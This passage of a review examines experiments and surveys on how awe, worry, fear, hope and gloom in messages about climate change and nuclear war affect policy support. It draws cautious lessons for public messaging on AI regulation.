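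The awe videos' effect on support for policies, 0.23, is about twice the effect of bad news about AI on support for regulation. But the control videos had nothing to do with the environment and did not ask viewers to do anything, so this figure combines the effects of awe, beautiful scenery and a direct request. The awe videos also raised support for policies by 0.17 more than the humorous videos did. This comparison is more informative because both sets of videos used the same pictures and ended with nearly the same request.

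Even that gap may overstate the effect of awe. Some participants complained that the jokes distracted from the scenery, so the comedian may have made the humorous videos less persuasive. Skurka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no version without an emotional appeal. Awe raised intentions to act more than any other outcome, but only 23 participants clicked a link to learn more about protecting the environment, too few to compare the groups.

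Skurka and colleagues found no sign that the effect on policy support depended on party. The awe videos increased belief in climate change most among Republicans, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and did not change it among Independents. They had not preregistered that analysis and could not fully explain the pattern.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether awe in messages about AI would raise or lower support for regulation. Its viewers felt awe at nature, which climate policy is meant to protect, whereas viewers of a message about AI would usually feel awe at the technology that the law would restrain. If people want to protect whatever amazes them, an impressive demonstration of AI could make them want fewer rules. A message closer to the nature videos would inspire awe at something AI might endanger, such as a craft developed over centuries, and promote a law to protect it.

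### Awe in a national survey

Surveys suggest that awe at AI was common even while people wanted controls. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, analysed the same survey that Bullock and colleagues used. Respondents felt excitement and awe most strongly among six emotions towards robots and AI, which also included respect, admiration, compassion and pride. They nevertheless supported public campaigns to slow AI development and a ban on data centers that could train AI smarter than humans. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that people wanted development to slow down but not stop.

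People with higher average scores across the six emotions saw less risk in AI, found it less threatening and trusted it more. That fits the prediction that awe builds enthusiasm, but awe makes up only a sixth of the average, and the researchers did not report how awe alone related to these views. They also counted awe as a positive emotion, although a respondent who found AI terrifyingly vast could also have reported the most awe. The survey was conducted in mid-2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, and familiarity may have reduced people's awe since then.

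### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns awe-inspiring messages about AI and measures support for regulation. The closest is a US survey experiment by Nikolova and co-authors from March and April 2024. According to its registration, *In AI We Trust?*, it compares how news of AI progress in linguistics, medicine and dating affects trust. Messages about AI's benefits, such as the optimistic speech used by Battiston and colleagues, have lowered demand for regulation slightly or not at all. However, Battiston and colleagues did not ask participants whether the speech amazed them.

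An experiment to fill the gap could describe one real AI achievement in three videos. The first would state the facts plainly, the second would add music and narration that convey wonder, and the third would use ominous music and narration. All three would need to mention the same risks, because a fact such as "the engineers cannot explain how it works" is a reason to want regulation whatever the tone. A control group would watch something unrelated. Repeating the experiment with several achievements would show whether the result depended on which one was used. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) reports experiments in which people felt less awe at art when they believed AI had made it, so AI-generated art might be a poor choice.

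The manipulation check would have to distinguish wonder from dread. *The development of the Awe Experience Scale (AWE-S)* (Yaden, Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) provides a questionnaire that measures several aspects of awe separately, and researchers could add questions about fear and powerlessness. The main outcomes would be support for a specific law, belief that citizens can get it passed, and a petition that people could sign straight away. Researchers could also ask about willingness to use AI, to see whether awe affects it differently from support for the law.

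The researchers could also test whether awe makes people scrutinize arguments more closely by randomly giving them either strong or weak arguments for the law. If Griskevicius and colleagues are right, awe should make the weak arguments less persuasive and leave the strong ones unaffected. If awe instead makes people enthusiastic about AI, support for the law should fall whichever arguments they read. If the ominous video makes people feel powerless, they might support the law as much as other participants do but sign the petition less often.

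The experiment would need thousands of people to compare awe's effect on weak arguments with its effect on strong ones, and more still to include the ominous video and the control group. The choice of panel matters too. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* found that people recruited through Prolific had more experience with AI than a nationally representative sample and saw less risk in it, even after adjustment for demographic differences. If familiarity reduces awe, as Tully and colleagues' theory implies, an experiment on Prolific could underestimate how strongly such messages affect the wider public.

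## Fear and hope in climate messages

Researchers have run few experiments on fearful or hopeful messages about AI, but dozens on messages about climate change. Climate change resembles AI risk more than tetanus or tooth decay does, because the harm is slow and shared, one person's precautions hardly reduce it, and most remedies depend on laws. The results on fear and hope conflict, perhaps partly because researchers call very different messages hopeful, from news that a problem is shrinking to stories of campaigns that won.

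### Worry, hope and support for climate policy

Smith and Leiserowitz (2013), in *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, surveyed 1,001 American adults in the winter of 2009–10. Respondents rated how strongly they felt ten emotions when thinking about global warming, and rated nine policies, from research on renewable energy to a higher gasoline tax. Emotions accounted for 50% of the variation in policy support, compared with 37% for political values and 23% for party, ideology and demographic traits.

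The table shows seven of the emotions. The last two columns give the difference in policy support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in each emotion. The first of these columns is adjusted for the other emotions, and the second is also adjusted for values, politics and general views of global warming. The figures in parentheses could be due to chance.

| Emotion | Felt it moderately or very strongly | Other emotions held equal | Values and politics held equal too |
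|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | 50% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Hope | 46% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Interest | 65% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Guilt | 25% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Fear | 36% | (−0.03) | (−0.01) |
| Anger | 44% | (−0.04) | (−0.01) |
| Disgust | 52% | −0.12 | (−0.04) |

Smith and Leiserowitz suggest that campaigners try "worry appeals" instead of fear appeals. In their view, worry leads people to look for information and solutions, while intense fear makes them turn away.

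The survey doesn't show that making people worried would win their support. Someone who thinks global warming is dangerous will probably both worry about it and want laws to limit it. The link between worry and support halved once the model included values and politics, and better measures of what people already believed might shrink it further. Smith and Leiserowitz acknowledge that a single survey can't establish causes, though they doubt that supporting a policy makes people worry. Even if they are right, worry and support could share a cause. Brosch (2021) reviewed later research in *Affect and emotions as drivers of climate change perception and action* and found that emotions were consistently among the strongest predictors of policy support, but also cautioned that correlations don't establish causes.

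Smith and Leiserowitz found that fear did not help predict support once they accounted for how worried people were. Fear and worry were closely correlated (0.67), so the model compares people who are equally worried but differ in how afraid they are. Fear seems to have predicted support when it was the only emotion considered, since they included only measures that had been significant separately. The finding is weak evidence about what a frightening article would do.

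Experiments also rank the emotions differently from the survey. Anger had no link with policy support in the survey, but Algan and colleagues found that their anger videos raised support for climate policies and their fear videos did not. Some survey respondents were probably angry at climate campaigners, and Smith and Leiserowitz explain the result for disgust in a similar way. AI polls have the same weakness, since people who say they are concerned about AI may be concerned that regulators will stifle it.

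### When hopeful news reassures people

In *Framing Climate Change*, Nabi, Gustafson and Jensen (2018) first tested Nabi's idea of emotional flow, from fear to hope. Some participants read about the threat of climate change and others did not. In each group, some then read about the gains from adopting a remedy, and others about the losses from failing to adopt it. An invented example of the two versions is "with this law, our children will breathe clean air" and "without this law, our children will breathe dirty air". Including the threat changed the content of the message, while switching between gains and losses came closer to changing emotion alone.

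The gain version aroused more hope and the loss version more disappointment. According to the mediation analysis, hope was the main link between the gain version and both support for climate policy and willingness to campaign for it. The researchers randomised the wording but not the hope, so this analysis does not establish that hope caused either one. They also concluded that arousing emotions in sequence helps, but none of the four groups read the remedy before the threat. The experiment supports describing a threat and then a remedy, but it does not show that the order matters.

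Other hopeful messages may make people complacent. In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) asked whether such news would encourage people to do more. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk, felt less distress and were less motivated to help reduce emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more capable of solving the problem, though the researchers had thought it might.

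Hornsey and Fielding write in their title that a focus on progress "weakens mitigation motivation". Their abstract reports a difference between the optimistic and pessimistic messages, which alone can't show whether good news lowered motivation or bad news raised it. If the groups were equal in size, with about 144 people each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a small gain in perceived efficacy.

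Still, it makes sense that the optimistic message did not motivate people. News that emissions have stopped growing gives the reader nothing to do. Similarly, in Roniger's data on AI, people who felt more hope were less likely to support a pause. A company that announces a breakthrough in controlling its models could have the same effect on the public, whether or not it intends to.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

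Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 messages and exercises in a single experiment, known as a tournament or megastudy. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 or a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies on scales from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a post on social media. Finally, they could search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a tree for each page completed, up to eight per person.

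The gloomy message presented climate change as faster and more dangerous than scientists had expected, with pictures and talk of "what terrors are possible". It combined frightening facts with a frightening tone, so the experiment did not separate content from emotion.

This frightening message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1 points, more than any other message. The post described eating less meat and dairy as an easy way to cut emissions and fight climate change. People who had just read the message may have welcomed a simple tip to pass on, as Witte's model predicts when a threat comes with an easy remedy.

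The same message reduced the number of trees people planted, and its effect on policy support was unremarkable. Writing a letter for a young child to read in 2055 raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6 points. Examples of successful collective action, such as the repair of the ozone layer, also raised support for climate policy, mainly among people who believed at least moderately in climate change.

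Gloom may have reduced tree planting by making it seem futile. Participants may also have run out of patience, since the treatments that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, and the number task came last. Writing the letter to a child also reduced planting, although it wasn't an especially gloomy task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each treatment took, some of the negative effects remained, so impatience may not be the whole explanation.

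Vlasceanu and colleagues also found that, in every group, people more willing to share the post planted more trees. They see this as a sign that sharing did not make people less willing to help. The evidence is weak, because people who care about the climate will do more of both.

No treatment lowered policy support on average, but the gloomy message seemed to lower it among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. This is less certain than the average results because the researchers estimated belief from what people said after the message, instead of asking beforehand. Someone who was annoyed by the message and so gave lower ratings for both belief and policy support would look like a sceptic whom the message had pushed away. There were also few sceptics to study, since average belief was about 86. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About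 Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* summarises other research suggesting that dire warnings can lead some people to discount the evidence for global warming.

A campaign that judged these treatments by shares would choose the gloomy one, even though it is not the best choice for policy support or effort. AI campaigners are likely to make this mistake because shares are easy to count.

### Imagined futures and successful campaigns

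Two American tournaments have since tested fearful and hopeful approaches more closely, with different results. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, recruited 7,624 people who already believed in climate change and compared 17 treatments with a control group that did no exercise. Four groups of about 375 people each imagined and wrote about either a bad future that people could have prevented or a good one that climate action had brought about. The future happened either to the participant or to a fictional character.

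Imagining oneself in the bad future raised people's intentions to act more than any other treatment, and it also increased their fear, anger and perceived risk. The bad future raised intentions less when it happened to a character, and neither version of the good future raised them significantly. The exercises differed in content as well as emotion but were otherwise alike, so this is an unusually close comparison of a frightening message with a hopeful one.

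The study's results favour fear, with some reservations. With groups of 375, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or larger, so it may have missed a small benefit from the good futures. It also measured intentions rather than behaviour, and seven of the 12 actions were private ones such as driving less. The researchers had planned to record who clicked through to real petitions, but a programming error lost some of the data.

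Sinclair and colleagues also tested efficacy. People who were told how much various actions would cut emissions rated those actions as more effective but did not intend to do more of them. Imagining the bad future made people intend to do more but did not raise their effectiveness ratings. These results are weaker evidence against the health theories than they seem, because people rated only how much an action would help if many people took it. They did not rate whether many people would take it, which is the main doubt a citizen has about signing a petition.

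Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, addressed that doubt by testing 17 treatments on 31,324 Americans, about 1,740 in each group. In one of the most successful treatments, people were told how the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group, had helped to win the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that funds clean energy. They were also told that taking part in such campaigns would make them happier and connect them with others.

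This message raised public advocacy, such as joining a newsletter or committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (0.30 standard deviations). It raised political advocacy, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative, by 6 points (0.16). A message that paired frightening predictions with injustice and a remedy did less well. So including a remedy doesn't guarantee that a frightening message will do best. But each approach had only one version, and the frightening message may have done worse because it was less well written.

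Goldwert and colleagues ran follow-up experiments to separate the two parts of the winning message, evidence that campaigns succeed and the promise of good feelings. Both parts helped, but they worked better together than alone. The effect came mainly through efficacy. These experiments are good evidence that a pleasant emotion can add to an argument, but the emotion was the pleasure of joining in, not hope about the climate.

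Participants could also write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered, or give money to an environmental organisation. In the control group, 41% wrote a letter. The message that worked best for letters presented climate action as patriotic and raised this figure to about 47%, by my calculation from the published odds ratio. The message that worked best for donations appealed to keeping American nature pure. A different message increased political advocacy most overall. Few people answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, so the researchers could not tell whether any effect lasted.

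The two tournaments differ in their participants, exercises and outcomes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Goldwert and colleagues found that a treatment about the costs of climate change to the participant's own household worked best for private habits such as flying less, which fits Sinclair and colleagues' finding on personal threats. Evidence of successful campaigns did more for political action. However, Sinclair and colleagues' bad-future treatment also raised intentions to take collective action, so it would be too simple to conclude that fear works for habits and efficacy for politics.

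Changing only the tone of a climate message may do very little to make people act. According to *be Worried, be VERY Worried* (2018), expressing negative emotions in a message neither increased nor reduced petition signing. People said they preferred unemotional messages, although emotional ones were closer to how they felt about climate change.

### Climate change as a health problem

Campaigners can also make a distant threat feel closer by changing its subject, for example from the environment to health. Chan, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, reviewed 54 studies of written messages that presented climate change, pollution or other environmental damage as a danger to health. The studies varied the content of the messages but seldom measured emotion. The effects on emotion were also inconsistent. Two studies found no effect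 on hope, and one found that students felt less hopeful.

Health messages raised perceived threat and usually raised support for policy. Four of the five studies that compared health messages with no message, or with a message on another subject, found that they increased support for climate policy or government action. Five studies found that health messages did better than messages about nature and ecosystems, and four found no difference.

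Four randomised experiments tested whether health messages led people to take a real step, such as clicking a link to sign a petition. The messages made no difference in two experiments, and in the other two they led fewer people to act than ordinary climate messages did. Chan and colleagues suggest that a narrow focus on personal health may have felt too threatening. In one study, messages about how fossil fuel executives and politicians had hidden the truth raised support for climate policies but not real advocacy.

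The review counts results instead of averaging them, so it can't show how large the effects are and gives a small study as much weight as a large one. Only eight of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of five quality standards, though many lost points for not describing how they randomised people, which survey software usually does properly. The gap between opinion and action is still worth taking seriously, because Battiston and colleagues found the same gap with their pessimistic speech about AI and jobs.

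### From climate to AI

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about climate than about AI regulation. Most of Goldwert and colleagues' treatments had limited effects on Republicans, although the appeal to purity increased their financial support for climate action. Navigator found that most Republicans want more regulation of AI, so campaigners don't yet face an opposing party. That could change, as it did with the Green New Deal, a package of climate policies. Liberals and conservatives both liked it when they first heard of it, but conservatives later turned against it, especially those who followed conservative media. If one party adopts AI regulation as its cause, experiments from 2024 may overstate how well the same messages work on the other party's supporters.

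The threat from AI is also less familiar than climate change. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, report that 73% of Americans believe climate change is happening, and most of them have heard the warnings for years. Most people in Engagious's dial tests had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in. A message about AI can therefore tell people something new, and may change perceived risk more than a climate message does.

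Hopeful messages about AI may also be less likely to cause the complacency that Hornsey and Fielding found, because the danger is less familiar. Good news can reassure a reader who has worried about emissions for years. But someone who has never thought about losing control of AI learns of the danger from the same article that describes the efforts to prevent it, which may be why Roniger's hope article raised support for a regulator in 2023. As more readers start out worried about AI, news of progress in AI safety may start to reassure them, as good news about emissions did.

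The biggest difference from AI is that people know the climate remedies. In Smith and Leiserowitz's survey, 85% supported research into renewable energy and 34% supported a 25-cent rise in gasoline tax, so respondents could tell a cheap policy from a costly one. Goldwert and colleagues could point to a law that campaigners had helped to pass, and Vlasceanu and colleagues to a hole in the ozone layer that governments had agreed to repair. Licensing AI models is less familiar, and there is no well-known case of a regulator keeping a powerful AI system under control. An AI campaigner copying the successful climate message would have to cite a success from another field, such as drug safety or the ozone layer. Readers might not accept the comparison, particularly if the same message has just described AI as unlike anything people have had to control before.

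## Fear and hope in messages about nuclear war

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors fall ill. More than 80 million people watched it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that warnings of extinction from AI don't mobilise the public, treat the film as an exception that changed both opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. Researchers who surveyed Americans in 1983 found that it had much less effect.

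### What changed after the film

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, cites 14 papers that tested whether the film changed the nuclear policies people preferred. None found a change. Some used national samples and others a single classroom, and they questioned people minutes, days or months after the broadcast. Views on arms control and defense spending stayed essentially the same, as did trust in leaders' handling of war and peace. About 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, in which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, so there was little room for support to grow. The film also recommended no policy.

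Viewers thought about nuclear war more often for several weeks afterward, and became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Some also worried more, particularly less-educated viewers. Few took political action. The White House, Congress and the networks did not receive large numbers of letters or calls, though some people called an antinuclear phone line or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to ask for information.

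Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that polls about government policy had missed the film's real effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less desire to survive one, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

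That combination is odd under Witte's model, in which a greater threat and weaker efficacy should make people defensive. It may only reflect how easy it is to state an intention. The fall in efficacy is also uncertain, because Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on efficacy. Fiske based that conclusion partly on two earlier papers by Schofield and Pavelchak.

### Viewers and non-viewers

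Researchers could not randomly assign people across the country to watch the film, and those who chose to watch differed from those who didn't. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to see it. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 feel they can influence politics, and 60% of them watch, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 39% of viewers and 22% of non-viewers would feel they can influence politics, a gap of 17 percentage points, even if the film had no effect on that feeling.

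Schofield and Pavelchak dealt with this by comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones. But many of the changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not watched, probably because news programmes, schools and campaign groups had discussed the film for weeks. Comparing viewers with non-viewers therefore underestimates the combined effect of the film and its publicity. The change over time may overestimate it, because it also includes the effects of other news. For example, new American Pershing II missiles began arriving in West Germany three days after the broadcast, which could itself have worried people.

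Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) timed their surveys most closely. For *Before and after the day after*, they telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it. Little else could have changed opinion in those few hours, but the method can't detect effects that took days to develop. Daniel and colleagues, by contrast, gave anxiety questionnaires to only 37 people, immediately before and after they watched the film. Those questionnaires can show whether viewers were upset when the film ended, but not whether they wanted different policies or how long the feeling lasted.

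Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that the film did not change policy preferences much, because their results agree even though their designs are weak in different ways. They are weaker evidence about worry and intentions, where the results were uneven.

### Threat, efficacy and antinuclear action

Fiske found that most people did nothing about nuclear war, even though they expected to die in one. The minority who campaigned thought about it often and believed that citizens could prevent it. In 1986 Wolf, Gregory and Stephan used Rogers's protection motivation theory to predict who would join this minority. By Fiske's account, the results supported both parts of the theory. People intended to act when they thought nuclear war was terrible and likely, and when they felt politically capable and believed political action works.

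These were correlations between people's answers, not effects of a message, and efficacy could result from activism as well as cause it, since someone who organises a march learns that it can be done. Later surveys had mixed results on efficacy. Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992), in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, questioned 140 adults about the arms race and found that perceived threat and belief in the available tactics both distinguished peace activists from others. In *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism* (Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue, 2000), people's attitudes to nuclear weapons predicted their intentions and behaviour, but efficacy did not.

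In the most useful experiment, McClenney and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive a frightening message about nuclear arms, one meant to build efficacy, or one that only gave information. The frightening message made men less likely to act than either of the others did, but it made women more likely to act. The researchers attribute this to a "macho" response to fear among men. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better on audiences with more women, so the direction of the difference is plausible. But the difference comes from one experiment and could be due to chance, and an analysis that pooled the sexes might have found no effect of fear.

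Fear can also lead people to protect themselves privately. Fiske describes survivalists, who agreed with the campaigners that nuclear war was likely but thought political action could not prevent it. They believed it was survivable, so they built shelters and stored food.

Some campaigners also doubted the use of fear. *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that activists had numbed many people with "bombing run" speeches, which described the destruction of the audience's own city. It recommended anger, love, hope and action instead. Nobody seems to have tested that advice in an experiment on nuclear war. The closest test is the efficacy message in McClenney's study, which did better than the fear message only among men.

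### Nuclear winter and retaliation

Researchers largely lost interest in the subject when the Cold War ended. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened 18,505 records and found 256 articles published since then. They report that interest has returned, but that there is no coherent research community yet and much of the work consists of scattered, one-off studies.

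*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) reports one of the newer experiments, a January 2023 survey of 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited through Prolific. Half of each group spent a minute looking at two infographics on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Most people lack this information. In the worst case the infographics described, a full war between the US and Russia would starve five billion people. These participants also learned that scientists dispute the scale of nuclear winter.

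All participants then read invented news reports in which Russia explodes three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, and rated possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia. Ingram reports that the infographics cut support for nuclear retaliation by 16% in the US and 13% in the UK. These are relative changes, and the table gives the absolute changes in percentage points, with p-values calculated from the published counts and percentages.

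| Group | No infographics | Infographics | Change, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 21.1% | 17.5% | −3.6 | 0.08 |
| UK | 20.9% | 18.0% | −2.9 | 0.15 |
| Both countries | 21.0% | 17.7% | −3.3 | 0.02 |
| US Democrats | 24.6% | 15.8% | −8.8 | 0.002 |
| UK Conservatives | 33.3% | 22.3% | −11.0 | 0.06 |

On the usual two-sided test, the two countries' results are significant only when combined, although Ingram describes all the findings as significant. The effect is about 0.08 standard deviations, slightly less than the effect of bad news on support for AI regulation. Ingram's main section also swaps the two countries' counts. The table uses the counts from the summary, which match the published UK total exactly and the US total to within one person.

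The summary emphasises that support fell by a third among voters for the governing parties. The number of supporters fell by 30 among Democrats, from 96 to 66, but by only 27 in the whole American sample, so it rose slightly among all other Americans, from 62 to 65. Perhaps Democrats trusted the science more, or would have paid more attention to any message about a war that a Democratic president might have to fight. With subgroups this small, it is safer to conclude that the average effect was small and its distribution is unknown.

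The experiment varied content, and Ingram did not ask people how they felt. Before seeing the infographics, one group answered questions about how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation. The control group was not asked these questions, so the questions may have contributed to any difference between the groups. Ingram also does not describe how he assigned participants to the groups.

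### Messages against the ban treaty

In 2017, 122 countries without nuclear weapons agreed on a treaty to prohibit them. The US government opposed it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested whether the government's arguments persuaded a public that mostly favoured disarmament. The researchers surveyed 1,219 Americans, showing some of them official criticism of the treaty and telling others what social groups thought of it.

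Both kinds of message raised opposition to the treaty. Official criticism had the largest effect, particularly claims that the treaty would harm security or was flawed as an institution. None of the messages changed people's dislike of nuclear weapons much. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reanalysed the data, found no coding errors that undermined the conclusions and got the same main result. They also found that women responded more to the security arguments and men more to the institutional ones.

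The experiment varied arguments and messengers, not emotion, though an argument about security presumably works partly by making people afraid of being undefended. Its lesson for AI campaigners is that people can support a goal and still oppose a law meant to achieve it. Americans could go on disliking nuclear weapons while turning against a treaty to ban them. Two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but that figure does not show how well support for a particular bill would hold up if the government or industry said it would let China win.

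A survey that presents only one side of an argument cannot measure how people respond when they hear both. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), describes a 2025 study that gave Americans competing arguments for and against using nuclear weapons. AI researchers could copy this design by showing a company's reply to half of the people who read a frightening article about AI.

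Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025) follows American officials as a nuclear missile approaches the US. Just Security's *Could "A House of Dynamite" Spark a Public Rethink of Nuclear Risk?* (2025) records strong reactions from both supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons, but these people already had a position, so their reactions are a poor guide to what other viewers thought. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study of the film's effect on viewers' opinions.

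### Did living memory make the difference?

If *The Day After* did move people, it may have had an advantage that AI campaigners lack. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that in 1983 many millions of people had lived through the Second World War. They argue that people engage more readily with a danger they can connect to their own experience, and that nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

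The history of nuclear protest does not fit well with the idea that memory of the war was the main cause of concern. If it were, concern should have been strongest just after 1945 and declined as the wartime generation aged. But according to Meyer, who studies protest movements, the first wave of broad concern lasted only a few years, until fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* covers a later slump, from 1963 to 1980, when most American adults could still remember the war. Concern revived in the early 1980s, by which time no American under 38 had been alive when Hiroshima was bombed.

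Differences between age groups also make it hard to argue that memories of the war made people receptive to these messages. In Fiske's review, older generations were more willing than younger ones to accept the use of nuclear weapons, and the young were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from *The Day After*. This doesn't show that remembering the war made people less cautious, because age groups differ in much besides their memories.

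A film about the actual bombings was no more effective than fiction at changing policy preferences. In a 1970 study that Fiske describes, people who watched *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* became more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but their policy preferences did not change. By contrast, learning about nuclear winter, which has never happened, slightly reduced support for retaliation.

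A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. After Hiroshima, antinuclear campaigners never had to prove that the bomb worked, even to people who did not remember the war. AI campaigners have to argue that the danger is real, which may be why the Hugging Face break-in seemed to impress the Engagious groups more than executives' predictions did. On this view, AI messages need a documented event that people find believable, but people need not have lived through it. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same warning about losing control of AI and adding a real incident to one group's version.

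People also forget dangers that have a precedent. *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, by Lytle and Karl, reports two surveys of more than 1,500 Americans, most of whom did not think about the possibility of a nuclear attack, though this varied with age and media use. Ingram's participants were more likely to know about nuclear winter from the debates of the 1980s than from recent news or research, but only 5% of Britons and 9% of Americans claimed a good understanding from that period.

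### Did public fear produce the treaties?

The larger claim is that fear of nuclear war, spread by films and protests, forced governments to limit their weapons. No experiment can test this, because nobody can repeat the Cold War with a less fearful public. But the historical record can support or contradict some of the claim's implications.

If public alarm led to arms control, treaties should follow periods of alarm. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere came after years of protest against fallout, and the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles came after the nuclear freeze movement. But the superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, during what Boyer calls a period of apathy, so public alarm was not necessary for a treaty. Treaties could also reduce alarm, since ending visible nuclear tests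 gives people a reason to stop worrying.

Fiske reports that majority support for a mutual freeze had held steady since 1945, through both arms races and arms control, so it cannot explain the timing of arms control. Any public influence on that timing must have come from something that varied, such as how much people cared about the issue or how many of them organised. Fear alone did not determine which policy people wanted. In the late 1940s, fear of the Soviet Union was an argument for building more bombs.

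In the popular story about *The Day After*, President Ronald Reagan watched the film that autumn and then sharply reversed his rhetoric and policy. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) tells this story but also describes other causes from those months, including a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders mistook for preparations for war, and says that Reagan already privately wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The film may have strengthened his view, but this account gives no way to separate its effect from that of the exercise. Ingram similarly writes that the theory of nuclear winter influenced Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev when they met in 1985 and 1986. If so, the fear that mattered was felt by two leaders who could sign a treaty, and surveys of the public would not have detected it.

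Public pressure may still matter for getting nuclear-armed states to sign the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. The ban came from governments worried about what a nuclear war would do to bystanders. Kause and colleagues count 95 countries that have signed it, none of which has nuclear weapons. This would be expected if governments give up weapons only under pressure from their own voters, but also if they never give up weapons they think they need.

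## Backlash, avoidance and fatalism

A frightening message about AI can fail in four ways. It may have no effect. It may cause backlash, moving people away from the position it is meant to support. It may cause defensive avoidance, in which people ignore or play down the threat to relieve their fear. Or it may cause fatalism, the belief that the outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Each should produce a different pattern of results in an experiment that compares readers of the message with a control group.

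| Failure | Perceived risk | Belief that a remedy would work | Support for regulation | What AI studies have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Often, but many studies could miss a small effect |
| Backlash | Could go either way | Could go either way | Lower | Average support for regulation, in several experiments with control groups |
| Defensive avoidance | Unchanged or lower | Could go either way | Unchanged or lower | Only hints, such as credibility ratings and drop-out |
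| Fatalism | Unchanged or higher | Lower | Unchanged or lower | Very little |

Defensive avoidance can cause backlash, because someone who copes with fear by deciding that the danger is exaggerated may also become less supportive of regulation. An experiment that measures only support for regulation can detect the backlash but not its cause.

Many experiments that find no effect were too small to detect one. But the near-zero effect of Algan and colleagues' fear videos on climate policy views was precisely estimated, which is fairly convincing evidence that the videos failed. Positive results can also fail to replicate. In 2018, Skurka and three colleagues found that a threatening climate message made young adults see more risk and become more willing to engage in activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional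 Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and found neither effect.

### Dire warnings and belief in a just world

The best-known evidence of backlash comes from two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), they argued that dire messages about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. People who believe in a just world think that everyone generally gets what they deserve. A warning that innocent children will suffer contradicts this belief, and people can resolve the contradiction by doubting the warning.

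In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates reported how sceptical they were about global warming and how strongly they believed in a just world. They then read an article that opened with facts from the United Nations' climate panel. For half, it ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the rest, with possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. According to the Association for Psychological Science, students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions became more open to the evidence and had more faith that science could solve the problem. The two endings differed in content as well as emotion, since only one offered solutions.

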